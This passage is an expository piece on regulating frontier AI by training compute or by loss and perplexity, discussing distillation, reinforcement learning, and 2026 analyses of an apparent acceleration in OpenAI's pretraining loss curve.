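Distillation produces larger gaps. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the total, but its list does not mention the compute used to train the model that generates the data. Ho adds that distillation also does not fit the usual meaning of effective compute, because it lets a developer reproduce an existing capability with less compute but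 not surpass the teacher with the same compute the teacher used.

The threshold also leaves out computation after release. A reasoning model may solve harder problems by writing at greater length, which does not change its training total. Within training, a FLOP count gives little weight to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by writing many answers. Generating those answers takes a lot of chip time per operation, so this stage would make up a larger share of a total in chip-hours or dollars than of one in FLOP.

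### Limits and trends based on loss

A rule could instead limit what a model achieves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies use perplexity, a measure equivalent to the loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers this much better than tracking compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration. A developer with a better algorithm can train a more capable model without exceeding a limit on FLOP, but a limit on loss would still apply to that model.

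A limit on loss would also miss progress from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who responded by publishing his company's loss curve, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35–75%). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

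OpenAI's figures also show why a trend needs a cost unit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots 13 OpenAI models by release date. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The horizontal axis shows only dates, so the curve doesn't establish that algorithms have been improving seven times as fast. Loss depends on effective compute. If that grew 100× in some period, the curve would be the same whether the cause was 100 times more operations with the same methods, 100× better methods with the same number of operations, or 10× of each.

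In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that relies on both factors. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained several larger models with computing power it had not been able to use. On this account, neither research nor spending had to speed up much, because the gains of several years appeared on the plot within a few months. gw presents this as the default explanation, which any alternative should have to improve on, but does not claim to know that it is true.

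The older data points fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the main exception, GPT-4.5, was a larger model. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period through post-training and reasoning, so the slow part of the curve understates progress, while the fast part may overstate it. Some of the curve's shape could also be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the test text is a small sample of the company's own code.

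Knowing each model's training FLOP would settle much of the disagreement. Given a scaling curve for the older methods, analysts could then calculate how many operations those methods would have needed to reach each new model's loss, and divide by the number the new model used. Chip-hours and chip type would show how much faster OpenAI had become at carrying out operations, and the cost of each run would show how much of the growth in FLOP came from higher spending.
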